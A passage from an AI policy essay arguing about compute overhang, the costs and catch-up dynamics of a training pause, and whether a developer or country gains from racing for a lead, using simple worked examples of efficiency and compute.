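where T is training compute. If A and T both start at 10, capability is 100. Research that raises A to 40 then achieves nothing while T stays at 10. Once T rises to 40 as well, capability jumps to 1,600, whereas it would have reached only 400 without the extra research. But researchers may not find many ideas of this kind during the pause. They would have little reason to look for ideas they couldn't use, and no large training runs to test them on.

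The main overhang argument against a pause is that it trades slow progress now for fast progress later, when the systems are more dangerous. Governments and safety researchers would then have less time to react to each new model. Christiano makes a similar argument about RLHF. The overhang argument is strongest against a pause that stops AI companies from training models but lets chip production continue. Any developer that secretly ignored such a pause would also have more chips to use.

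There are good replies to this objection. Companies buy chips because they expect to sell better models, so a long pause would probably reduce investment, and effort might not grow at all. The agreement could also cover chips, which a government can count and locate, and limit how quickly training budgets grow after the pause. Companies learn to manage very large training runs partly by doing slightly smaller ones, so they might not be able to skip straight to the largest run their chips allow.

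Overhang also doesn't make the pause bring powerful AI forward. In the calculation above, efficiency is always lower than it would have been without the pause, though the difference becomes small. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on what people do with the extra year and how much they lose by having less time between later models.

If a developer pauses alone, how long it stays behind depends partly on how easily it can copy its competitor's ideas. In the example with two developers, suppose both have finished three doublings and one stops for a year. If it can copy ideas without delay, with a quarter of the work needed to find them, it catches up four months after it resumes. If it can't copy, it stays a year behind. And if AI research is accelerating, a year's pause could leave it too far behind to catch up.

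### Whether a lead is worth racing for

If ideas get harder to find and leak within months, racing produces little lasting advantage. The leader funds the hardest discoveries, but followers get most of the benefit. A government worried about falling behind could let another country lead and still have similar models within a year, if it keeps enough chips and skilled people to use what it copies. This weakens the argument that a country or company must accept more risk because someone else will otherwise get there first. Companies may race anyway, since a few months' lead can be worth billions in sales.

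The possibility of acceleration, by contrast, strengthens the incentive to race. If a three-month lead could turn into a ninefold advantage, each developer has a strong reason to be ahead when acceleration starts, and to hide its methods and hold back its best models so that nobody can copy them. Even a modest chance of a decisive lead could outweigh the commercial value of an ordinary one.

But the same acceleration would make racing more dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden jumps in capability leave less time to put safeguards in place, and a developer with a three-month lead might have to spend all of it on safety work to avoid deploying a system it couldn't control. So an incentive to race is not a good argument for racing, especially if the developers could agree to slow down and check that the others did.

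The record so far fits the first picture better. Followers have stayed within months of the leaders, apparently with much less compute, and the best available estimate is that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. That could change without the lag in months growing. In the accelerating example, the follower stays three months behind while the leader's efficiency advantage grows from 1.3-fold to 9-fold. The gap in capability, such as the 8 points on Epoch AI's index, is therefore a better sign of a decisive lead than the number of months.
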